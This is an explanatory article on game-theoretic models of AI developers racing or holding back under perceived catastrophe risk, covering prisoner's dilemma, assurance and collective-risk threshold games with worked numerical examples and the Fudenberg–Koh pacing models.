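# Whether greater perceived catastrophe risk makes AI developers cooperate or race harder

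## The question, and the games used to study it

A small number of companies are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence, and the heads of some of them warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, disagree about how developers will compete if they believe this warning. In some models, developers who fear a shared disaster hold back, while in others they carry on as before or race harder.

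Two of those company heads came close to posing the problem in Davos on 20 January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace than he expected might be good for society but would take some coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected AI to overtake people sooner than Hassabis did, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished for five to ten years. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow down. He had China in mind, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, and said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between himself and Hassabis, which he was very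 confident they could work out.

In a separate Davos interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said. In the fuller answer, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces from Robert Wright's newsletter, he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use "unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

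*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a study of two firms developing a dangerous technology, combines these remarks so that Amodei seems to accept a pause on the same condition. The line it attributes to him ("I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world") was a reply to a remark that everyone should hope AI takes longer. The Forum's transcript, made by speech recognition, attributes the line to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* and the summary in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute it to Amodei. Either way, both men wanted a slower pace, but neither offered to slow down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development by September.

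The hopeful prediction is that fear makes developers slow down, pause or spend on safety, even though this weakens their position. A developer that thinks disaster is unlikely has little reason to give up the gains from speed. As disaster seems more likely, those gains are worth less, because a catastrophe would wipe them out, and at some point each developer would rather hold back provided the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, derive this pattern for two profit-seeking firms and find that an unrestrained race is no longer stable when the risk is high enough. Something similar happens in the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group that misses a contribution target has some probability of losing what its members hold.

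The pessimistic prediction is that the same fear will either not affect the race or speed it up. Racing here means advancing capabilities as fast as possible instead of waiting or prioritizing safety work. If a rival's unsafe system would ruin everyone, a developer that holds back suffers the same ruin and also gives up its chance of winning. The catastrophe then counts equally against racing and holding back, so it doesn't affect the decision. In the model in Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a more severe catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a system despite expecting a loss from doing so.

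### What "greater risk" can mean

Models that seem to contradict each other may be varying different quantities, such as the probability of disaster and the damage it would cause. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) combines these two into a single number, the expected damage. That is adequate for many purposes, and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 and a one-in-five chance of losing 50 both give an expected damage of 10. But the two cases differ when disaster also destroys the winnings. Suppose the winner of a race gains 20, and only if no disaster occurs. At a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the gamble is worth 18 minus 10, or 8. At one in five, it is worth 16 minus 10, or 6. So a rise in expected damage can deter racing more when it comes from a higher probability of disaster than when it comes only from greater damage.

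Some models leave little room to vary the cost of a catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing (advancing capabilities only as fast as safety knowledge advances) would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

Many models describe danger by its hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of avoiding disaster for *t* years is e^(−λt). A hazard of 2% a year therefore gives an 18% chance of disaster over ten years.

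A developer's choice depends on how much of that hazard its own speed adds. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes from developing the technology, so it vanishes when development stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it depends on the gap between the most capable system and the level that safety work can handle, so a system already past that level stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. A developer that reads alarming news might conclude either that its next step is more dangerous than it had thought, which is a reason not to take it, or that the world is in danger whatever it does.

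That last belief concerns background risk, which nobody's choice affects, and it gives no direct reason for restraint, because subtracting the same loss from every outcome doesn't change which choice is better. Over a longer horizon it may even work against caution, since someone who doubts there will be another ten years has less reason to invest in safety work that takes ten years to produce benefits. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Growiec and Prettner in which people grow more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in reducing it.

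All these quantities, including the payoffs that guide a player in a game, are the player's own estimates. A frightening report can therefore change how players act even if the actual danger hasn't changed, and players may not react when the danger grows. Their estimates could be far from the actual danger. Conitzer doubts that anyone yet understands the technology's risks well enough to call it safe.

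### The basic games, with numbers

In Conitzer's example, two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. A party that starts it gains 1 but causes an expected damage of *r* to both. Conitzer works out two extremes for the case where both start: either the damages add up to 2*r*, or the second project adds no danger and the total stays at *r*. He thinks the truth probably lies in between.

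The table shows the halfway case, where the second project adds half as much damage as the first, with *r* at 0.8. In each cell, the first number is developer A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.2, −0.8 |
| A holds back | −0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Racing is better for A whatever B does. If B races, A gets −0.2 by racing and −0.8 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 0.2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets −0.2, though each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

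Now raise the expected damage and leave everything else as it is. The next table gives one developer's payoffs.

| Expected damage *r* | Both race | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both hold back | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | Racing suits both |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | −1.25 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 2.5 | −2.75 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0 | Restraint pays regardless |

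When *r* is 1.5, A's best choice depends on the rival. If the rival holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −0.5 by racing, so A holds back. If the rival races, A gets −1.5 by holding back and −1.25 by racing, so A races. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, and it has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. Greater fear has made mutual restraint possible but not certain. Restraint becomes the better choice regardless of what the rival does only when *r* exceeds 2.

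The boundaries between the games come from comparing the gain from racing with the loss it adds. Racing against a restrained rival brings a gain of 1 and a loss of *r*, so it is worthwhile while *r* is below 1. Racing against a rival that is already racing adds a loss of only half of *r*, so it is worthwhile until *r* reaches 2. At each of Conitzer's extremes, one of the middle games disappears. If damages add up in full, both limits are 1, and the game passes straight from prisoner's dilemma to restraint. If the second project adds no damage, there is no prisoner's dilemma, and the assurance game continues however far *r* rises above 1, because racing remains a sensible reply to a rival who races.

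Conitzer compares that second extreme to two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may be made of highly flammable material. Neither would light a candle alone, but if the neighbour is burning candles anyway, going without makes the house no safer. He finds it odd that both would end up burning candles, since leaving them unlit looks like the natural starting point. His best explanation is habit. The tenants used to burn tiny, harmless candles, and each still expects the other to burn candles now that the shops sell only large ones.

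It matters which game the developers think they are in. Transformer called the position of the Davos speakers a prisoner's dilemma, but Hassabis's "I think so" does not fit that description well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested developer would carry on even if all its rivals paused. A developer that would really stop if the others did is in an assurance game. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh treat the situation as an assurance game when risk is high relative to the profit from further development. Amodei's complaint about enforcement is compatible with both games, since players in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement because each would cheat, while players in an assurance game need enough evidence that the other side is keeping its word. Hassabis's answer is also limited evidence, because it was hypothetical and given on a stage. Wright remarked at the time that it was easy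 to say, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree.

Policy analysts have argued over the same two games. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across most mental work), as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes that racing serves the racer's interest. Abraham, Kavner and Moon also start with the dilemma in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from an AI that does not act as its makers intended exceeds the advantage of moving first. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* similarly starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma, then moves to a version in which accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

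The risk in these games is shared, meaning that the damage hits every party, whoever caused it. If the risk were private, so that a setback hit only the party that took it, the strategic problem in the table would disappear. Racing would be worth 1 − *r* and holding back 0, whatever the rival did. At an *r* of 0.8 both would race and be better off for it, and at 1.5 both would hold back. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a private risk with human players. Each unsafe choice moved a participant ahead faster but raised that participant's own chance of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Their game was also a race, so the rival's progress still mattered, unlike in the simple table.

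The effect of greater fear depends on which developer feels it as well as on how much it has grown. In the halfway case, both developers might start out believing that *r* is 0.4. If B then reads something alarming and raises its estimate to 1.5 while A's stays the same, A still races whatever B does. B now expects −1.25 from racing and −1.5 from holding back, so it races too. B's alarm changes how B feels about the outcome but not what either developer does. If A had also come to believe that *r* was 1.5, both could have held back, as long as each knew that the other believed it.

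The table shows a greatly simplified game in which developers choose once, at the same time, and each one that races collects its gain. In Tan's model, by contrast, the first to deploy takes nearly everything, and in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can watch each other and respond.

The table also assumes that each player works out its best choice from what it expects the other to do. Evolutionary models instead start with a population that follows simple rules. Rules that earn higher payoffs spread by imitation, with some random switching, and the model predicts how common each rule becomes. Fernández Domingos and Han, for instance, let four rules compete: always safe, always unsafe, and two that respond to the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The danger of a disaster changes behaviour only by lowering the payoff of the rules exposed to it, so players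 need not fear the disaster or even know about it.

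## Threshold games in which higher risk brings cooperation

*Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) gives the clearest mathematical form of the prediction that higher risk brings cooperation. Santos and Pacheco had climate change in mind, but their evolutionary threshold game also fits developers deciding whether to pay for safety. It reduces a laboratory game that Milinski and colleagues published in 2008 to a single round and a yes-or-no choice.

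Each player belongs to a group of *N* and starts with an endowment *b*. Contributors give up a fraction *c* of it, or *cb*, and the others give nothing. If at least *M* members contribute, the group avoids disaster and everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, everyone in the group loses everything with probability *r*. In the AI case, contributing stands for restraint, *c* for the share of its position that a restrained developer gives up, and *r* for the perceived probability of catastrophe. Disaster always takes everything players have left, so higher risk in this model means a higher probability of disaster, not a larger loss.

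A player's contribution decides whether the group meets the target only when exactly *M* − 1 of the other *N* − 1 members contribute. It then removes a probability *r* of losing *b*, which is worth *rb*. If fewer of them contribute, the group misses the target either way, and if more contribute, it meets the target either way, so in both cases contributing wastes *cb*.

Suppose that a share *x* of a large population contributes and that groups form at random. The probability that exactly *M* − 1 of the other members contribute is

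C(*N*−1, *M*−1) · *x*^(*M*−1) · (1−*x*)^(*N*−*M*),

where C(*N*−1, *M*−1) is the number of ways to choose *M* − 1 people out of *N* − 1. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, calls this the pivot probability. Contributing pays on average when the pivot probability times *rb* is greater than *cb*. The endowment cancels, so contributors do better than free riders when

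*r* · C(*N*−1, *M*−1) · *x*^(*M*−1) · (1−*x*)^(*N*−*M*) > *c*.

Players copy those who earn more. The share of contributors, *x*, changes at a rate of *x*(1−*x*) times the difference between contributors' and non-contributors' average payoffs, so it grows while the inequality holds and shrinks while it fails.

When the game is played once, a group with exactly *M* contributors is in equilibrium as long as *r* is greater than *c*, because a contributor who withdrew would make the group miss its target, saving *cb* but losing *rb* on average. A group with no contributors is also in equilibrium, provided the target is at least two. Santos and Pacheco are therefore too pessimistic when they remark that rational players would all refuse to contribute because free riders always earn more than contributors in the same group.

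### A worked case

Santos and Pacheco's main example has groups of six, a target of three contributors and a cost of a tenth of the endowment. The condition becomes 10*r* · *x*²(1−*x*)³ > 0.1. The left side is largest when 40% of the population contributes, where it equals 0.346*r*. If *r* is below about 0.29, this maximum is less than the cost, and contributors die out from any starting point.

Above that level the two sides are equal at two values of *x*. The lower value is a tipping point, below which most groups are too far from the target for one more contribution to help, and contributors die out. Between the two values, contributors earn more than free-riders, so their share grows until it reaches the upper value, which is a stable mixture. Above the upper value, free-riders earn more because most groups would meet the target anyway. Solving the equation for several levels of risk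 gives the following values, along with the share of groups that would meet the target at the stable mixture.

| Probability of disaster *r* | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors | Groups meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 95% |

Greater risk allows cooperation to start with fewer contributors and leaves more of them once it has settled. The largest change comes when risk crosses the threshold of 0.29. A population that comes to see disaster as 30% likely instead of 25% likely moves from certain failure to a fair chance of success, while going from 75% to 100% changes little. Even when failure is certain to bring disaster, about a quarter of the population free-rides, and a population that starts with no contributors never gains any.

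### Chance and group size

An infinitely large population that starts below the tipping point can never cross it. Santos and Pacheco also worked out how a population of 50 would behave, where chance plays a part. At each step, one player compares its earnings with another's and usually copies the other if it earns more. With *b* set to 1, a player who meets someone earning 0.1 more copies them about 62% of the time. About one time in a hundred, a player switches at random.

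These mistakes favour cooperation. When *r* is 1, the tipping point is about six contributors out of 50, and a run of mistakes can carry the population past it. The stable mixture has about 30 more contributors than the tipping point, so mistakes are much less likely to carry the population back. Santos and Pacheco found that at high risk the population spends most of its time with contributors in the majority, wherever it began. Moving past the tipping point this way takes many players and many rounds of trial and error, and the few leading AI companies may have neither.

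Santos and Pacheco also varied the group size from 4 to 48, keeping the population at 50 and the cost at a tenth of the risk. Contributors were more common in small groups, whether the target was two contributors or half the group. The large-population formula gives the same pattern. With a target of two, the stable share of contributors is about 80% in groups of four and 29% in groups of twelve. Santos and Pacheco argue from this that many local climate agreements may work better than one world summit.

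The argument applies only partly to AI. In the model, each group faces its own disaster, and a group that meets its target is safe whatever other groups do. If one company's system could ruin everyone, three companies that sign a pact remain exposed to a fourth that did not. The relevant group is then everyone able to cause the disaster, and they cannot make it smaller by splitting into separate groups.

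### When one unsafe developer is enough

The version closest to that fear sets the target equal to the size of the group, so that a single developer who races is enough to expose everyone to disaster. Santos and Pacheco's proof covers only targets below the group size, although they also plot the case where all six members must contribute. Their formula extends to it directly. With *M* = *N*, there is only one way to choose the other contributors, and the factor (1−*x*)^(*N*−*M*) becomes 1. Restraint pays when

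*r* · *x*^(*N*−1) > *c*, or in other words when *x* > (*c*/*r*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

No stable mixture of cooperators and free riders remains. Free riding was attractive at high levels of cooperation because the group would probably succeed anyway, but now a single free rider makes the group fail. Restraint spreads to everyone if it starts above the tipping point and disappears if it starts below. De Jaegher proves the corresponding result for a game in which success is worth 1 to each player, and replacing the cost in that game with *c*/*r* gives the same tipping point. This is an *N*-player version of the two-player assurance game.

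For three developers and a cost of a tenth of the endowment, the tipping point is 0.71 when *r* is 0.2, 0.45 when *r* is 0.5 and 0.32 when *r* is 1. Three companies are not a large population, so it makes more sense to read *x* as the probability a developer assigns to each rival holding back. The developer should then hold back if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is at least *c*/*r*, which is 50% when the risk is 20% and 10% when the risk is 100%.

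So when risk is higher, developers need less confidence in each other to choose restraint, but they still need some. If a developer is certain that some rival will race, *x*^(*N*−1) is zero for that developer, and no value of *r* will make restraint worthwhile.

Requiring all six players to contribute, instead of three as in the earlier example, lets cooperation survive at lower risk but makes it harder to start. Cooperation can survive at any *r* above 0.1 instead of 0.29, but the tipping point when *r* is 1 rises from 0.12 to 0.63. De Jaegher highlights the first effect, which he admits is counterintuitive. A player is most likely to be decisive when a group needs either very few contributors or nearly all of them, so at high costs cooperation may survive at both extremes and fail in between. He connects this with the idea, which goes back at least to Kropotkin, that harsh conditions make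 cooperation worthwhile. In his model, harsher conditions mean a higher target, which makes each player more likely to be decisive, whereas a rise in *r* makes being decisive more valuable.

Conitzer's duplex with the candles is the two-player version. With a benefit of 1 and an expected damage of *r*, the formula reduces to *x* > 1/*r*, where *x* is the chance that the neighbour leaves the candles unlit. If the expected damage is 1.5, a tenant should leave the candles unlit when the neighbour is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If it is 4, any chance above one in four is enough. The greater the danger, therefore, the more the tenants must distrust each other for both to keep burning candles.

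Whether developers reason this way or simply imitate success matters a good deal. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009) studied a related game in which the reward grows with the number of contributors. They showed that when the group is the whole population, imitation ends with nobody contributing, whatever the target. Because everyone shares the same fate, free riders are always ahead of contributors by exactly the cost of contributing. Players who copy whoever is doing best will therefore copy the free riders, even if this leads the whole group to disaster. The same holds under Santos and Pacheco's payoffs. A company that judges restraint by whether its restrained rivals are falling behind is imitating in this way, but one that considers what would happen if it raced can still find restraint worthwhile.

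### Why a middling risk can be the worst

The effect of risk also depends on whether contributors end up worse off than free riders after a disaster. Under Santos and Pacheco's verbal rule, everyone loses whatever they have left, so both end up with nothing. But their formula still subtracts *cb* from a contributor's payoff after a disaster. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, use the verbal rule in their calculations, so contributing doesn't reduce a player's payoff if disaster strikes.

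This seems closer to a catastrophe that makes market share worthless, and it strengthens the hopeful prediction. With three developers and a cost of a tenth, it lowers the tipping point from 0.71 to 0.67 when *r* is 0.2, and from 0.32 to zero when *r* is 1. A developer that is sure to lose everything unless all hold back has nothing to lose by holding back, so any chance that the others will hold back is enough reason to do the same.

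Hilbe and colleagues distinguish three ranges of risk. At low risk, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium. At high risk, most populations learn to contribute enough to reach the threshold. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are possible, and populations often end up contributing nothing.

In their simplest case, two players each give nothing, half their endowment or all of it, and they need to raise one full endowment between them. A player who gives everything keeps nothing, so the choice is between giving nothing and giving half. If both give half, each keeps half. A player who gives nothing when the other gives half keeps everything with probability 1 − *r*, which is better on average if *r* is below one half. When *r* is above one half, giving half spreads once the fraction of the population doing it exceeds (1 − *r*)/*r*. This tipping point is 0.67 when *r* is 0.6 and 0.25 when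 *r* is 0.8.

If every starting mixture of the two behaviours is equally likely, the average payoff for *r* above one half is *r* − 1 + 1/(2*r*) endowments. It falls from half an endowment at an *r* of 0.5 to 0.41 at about 0.71, then rises back to half when disaster is certain. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, which include the players who give everything, payoffs are also lowest at intermediate risk, where the danger is already serious but many populations still fail to cooperate. A moderate increase in risk can therefore lower the average payoff even though it makes cooperation more common.

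Contributing in stages helps players cooperate. When Hilbe and colleagues let the two players contribute over two rounds, some could wait to see whether their partner gave anything before contributing, and more populations reached the target, especially at moderate risk. Larger groups failed more often, but more rounds partly offset this. They argue that the benefit comes from players being able to observe one another's actions, however short the time between them. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that if two parties would each be tempted to cheat over a single large donation, they could test each other's good faith with a series of small ones.

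Players also learn to delay their contributions. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated groups of six over ten rounds and found that at high risk the winning behaviour was to give nothing in the first half and a full fair share in the second. The delay did no harm because late contributions counted as much as early ones. When early contributions earned enough interest, players contributed in the first half instead. Restraint in AI may well lose value if it comes too late, but developers would respond to this only if they knew it.

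Developers would also need to know how much restraint is enough. In one set of Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, groups met a known target 95% of the time. The rate dropped to 80% when the target varied at random, and to 50% when it varied more. Some players then gave more than their share and others gave nothing. Nobody has established how much safety work would prevent an AI catastrophe, so developers face this kind of uncertainty as well as uncertainty about *r*.

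### When the risk moves or is unknown

In all these models, *r* stays the same whatever the players do. Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, object that countries' perception of the risk will change as their policies change. Two models from 2026 drop the assumption of a fixed, known risk, and in both, whether higher risk brings cooperation depends on more conditions.

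*Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) models cooperation, the risk of disaster and the cost of contributing as changing together. Free riding raises both the risk and the cost, while cooperation lowers them. The cost also rises with the risk. The danger created by free riding can make contributing more attractive, but it does not always restore cooperation. In the main model, the state with no contributors, maximum risk and maximum cost is stable whatever the other settings, because a lone contributor cannot meet the target and so nobody has a reason to go first, even when disaster is certain.

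Better outcomes can also be stable, and the starting levels of cooperation, risk and cost decide which outcome the population reaches. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, with groups of eight and a target of five contributors, the population can settle with 70% contributing, the cost at its minimum and *r* at about 0.22. About a fifth of groups would still miss the target. The risk stays above zero because a safer world gives people less reason to contribute. Wang and colleagues argue for acting early because the starting point matters. In a variant where higher contributions also reduce the risk, they suggest that even a temporary subsidy could move a population out of the bad state.

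Players also may not know how high the risk is. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a risk *r* that can be anything from 0 to 1 and varies from one game to the next. Some players always contribute, some never do, and a third type pays a fee to learn the current risk, then contributes only if it is above a fixed trigger level. A developer that promises to slow down once its tests show enough danger resembles this third type.

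The model has 60 players, with groups of six, a target of three and a cost of a tenth. These cautious observers spread best when the fee is low and the trigger is near 0.5, but they raise cooperation only when the trigger is lower. With a trigger of 0.2, they contribute in 80% of games, and cooperation is higher than in a population without them. With triggers of 0.6 and 0.8, cooperation is lower, because observers who wait for a high risk replace some players who would have contributed anyway. So a policy of responding to risk can reduce restraint if only a very high risk triggers it. The model also favours the observers by assuming that the fee always buys an accurate reading. Zhou and colleagues leave measurement errors to later work.

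### A game without a winner

These threshold games have no prize for being first, so a contributor doesn't risk losing one to a rival. A player who refuses to contribute keeps its own endowment if the group survives. Other players' contributions can make that survival more likely, but they don't add to the endowment, and no player gains an advantage when a rival contributes less. At worst, a contributor loses its contribution and the disaster happens anyway.

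The formulas represent this with a constant *c*: a developer gives up the same amount by holding back whether the others hold back or race. A prize for the winner could change that. A developer that raced while all the others held back would have the best chance of taking the prize, so it would give up the most by holding back when all the others did too. In these models, that is also when holding back is most attractive.

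## Why a few rational developers might slow down when the shared danger is high

Firms can hold back even when being ahead is rewarded. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each have a constant incentive to get ahead of the other, and ask when profit-seeking would still keep both to a safe pace. Any disaster ends both firms' profits, so greater risk in this model means a higher chance of disaster rather than greater severity.

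### Two firms and a moving safety line

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety work advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, that neither firm controls. Disaster can strike only while the more capable system is above the level that safety work can handle, and the hazard rate may rise as that gap widens.

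Until a disaster occurs, a firm earns e^(α·own capability − β·rival's capability), so its profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so only the danger or the rival's reaction can give a firm reason to slow down.

Two firms that start at the same point on the safety line can stay on it if both move at speed *g*. Their profits then grow at *g*(α−β) without danger, and at a discount rate of *r*, their future profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α−β)) times current profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α−β, but the constant hazard λ adds to the discount rate, so future profits are worth 1/(*r* − (α−β) + λ) times current profit.

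With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and racing is worth 1/(2+λ). The unit of time is arbitrary. If firms discount the future at 10% a year, one unit is 30 years, so hazards of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2 per unit are 1%, 3% and 4% a year.

Suppose first that each firm had to pick one speed at the start and keep it. The profit formula then gives one firm these values:

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Races alone | Paces alone | Kind of game |
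|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 | Racing suits both |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 | Assurance game |

Raising the hazard produces the same sequence of games as raising the damage did in Conitzer's example. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see each other's progress and change speed immediately, which makes cooperation easier than the table suggests.

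### What changes when firms can respond

At a hazard of 0.3, a rival's response makes little difference. A firm that races sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and its rival can at best keep level. The firm therefore gets at least 0.435 whatever its rival does. A pacing arrangement worth 0.4 is not enough to stop it from racing.

At 0.9, pacing becomes stable. A firm that broke away would get 0.417 if its rival kept pacing, which is more than the 0.4 it gets when both pace. But the rival sees the move and races too, which leaves the first firm with 0.345. Each firm can therefore pace for as long as the other has paced, and race forever after any departure. Racing from the start is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens gains nothing by slowing down.

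Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that stands on the safety line with a small lead, at a capability of 0.20 against its rival's 0.10. If the leader slows to safety's pace, the rival catches up. Continuing to race is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the rival keeps racing after it catches up and, by the same formula, 0.370 if both firms then keep to safety's pace. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what the rival will do after catching up, which the leader cannot yet observe. In this middle range, higher risk makes cooperation possible and better for both firms, but not certain.

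At 1.2, the same leader does better by slowing down (0.322) than by racing (0.313), even if its rival never stops racing. There is no danger while the leader is ahead and on the safety line, and that safe interval is now worth more than the lead. Racing in every situation is therefore no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that got ahead would do better by slowing down.

That last step is demanding. When two firms are exactly level, neither can lower the danger by slowing down alone, because the other would carry the frontier forward anyway. Each has to reason about what a leader would do, although neither is leading. Fudenberg and Koh call this range "pacing only", but the term refers only to a comparison between two strategies, pacing where possible and racing everywhere, so other equilibria may exist.

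### Where the cutoffs come from

Racing rather than pacing adds 1−*g* to a firm's speed. If the rival matches that extra speed, profits grow faster by (1−*g*)(α−β), which is 0.5 in the example, so both firms do better racing than pacing when the hazard is below 0.5. If the rival doesn't respond, the extra speed raises the firm's own profit growth by (1−*g*)α, which is 1 in the example. When the hazard is above 1, even that larger gain isn't worth the danger.

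The distance between the two cutoffs is (1−*g*)β, the rate at which one firm's extra speed hurts the other. The range of hazards in which the outcome depends on the firms' expectations is wider when they do each other more damage. Without any such damage, this range would vanish, and the firms would switch directly from racing to pacing as the hazard rose.

If the hazard rises with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth the same. The same cutoffs then apply. The discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but patience matters when the hazard rises, because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards late in a race.

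Faster safety progress also favours pacing, mainly because a firm that keeps to the safety line gives up less growth when the line moves faster. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.3 would move from the racing range into the middle one. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

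### Starting on the wrong side of the line

The values above assume that the firms start on the safety line. If their systems are already past it, they have to pause until safety catches up, and meanwhile the danger remains and their profits don't grow. Evenly matched firms will do this only if the pause is short enough. With a hazard of 0.9, they will wait at most 0.12 units of time, or just under four years if they discount at 10% a year. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they race forever.

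A higher hazard at first makes firms that are already exposed more patient. They will wait about five and a half years at a hazard of 1.2, and about ten at 5, which is about 17% a year. Beyond roughly that point the effect reverses, and at 20 they will wait less than seven years. They would probably not survive a longer wait, and because the hazard in this example is constant above the line, racing in the meantime does not increase it. Enough danger can therefore make these firms give up on restraint, even in a model built to show how danger produces it.

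### How far the result holds

Fudenberg and Koh show that below the lower cutoff, every equilibrium in which firms would actually carry out their threats is a permanent race, but only if firms also discount the future heavily enough. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.3, the discount rate is 3 and would have to exceed 4.7. Without that condition, they show only that racing is an equilibrium and that pacing forever from the safety line is not.

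They also give an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date when safety advances more than half as fast as a racing firm and the discount rate is above α. A firm can pause on its own and rely to some extent on its rival, which has its own profits to protect and so has reason to avoid a disaster that would hurt both.

Cooperation between firms is not always safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, two firms that care enough about the future can sustain an equilibrium in which they take turns pushing ahead, accept some danger, and both earn more than they would by pacing. This benefits both firms' shareholders, but the model leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

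*Racing to Ruin* also finds that greater danger can restrain firms, in a model where a firm that stops developing can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms observe each other perfectly, no equilibrium takes the technology past the level at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. At that level, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too. A higher hazard lowers that level. In an example where firms compete for market share and the hazard grows as the technology advances, the highest level they can reach is about 3.5 with a starting hazard of 0.2, 1.7 with 0.4, and zero with 0.8.

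In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, so it cannot restrain the remaining firm by threatening to resume racing. The danger must be high enough for the remaining firm to stop of its own accord. In the other model, pauses are reversible, so the threat to resume racing can support restraint at lower levels of danger. Both results weaken when firms learn of each other's moves late.

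Both models also have only two firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### Countries that could gain from a pause

Abraham and colleagues model countries instead of firms and treat AGI as a single event that one of two countries will reach first. The first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by shifting resources away from reducing risk. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected cost of *c*, so greater risk in this model means a larger *c*.

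Accelerating against a baseline rival brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is lower than this gain and an assurance game if it is higher. An assurance game therefore requires *c* to exceed only the expected gain from accelerating, not the whole advantage of being first.

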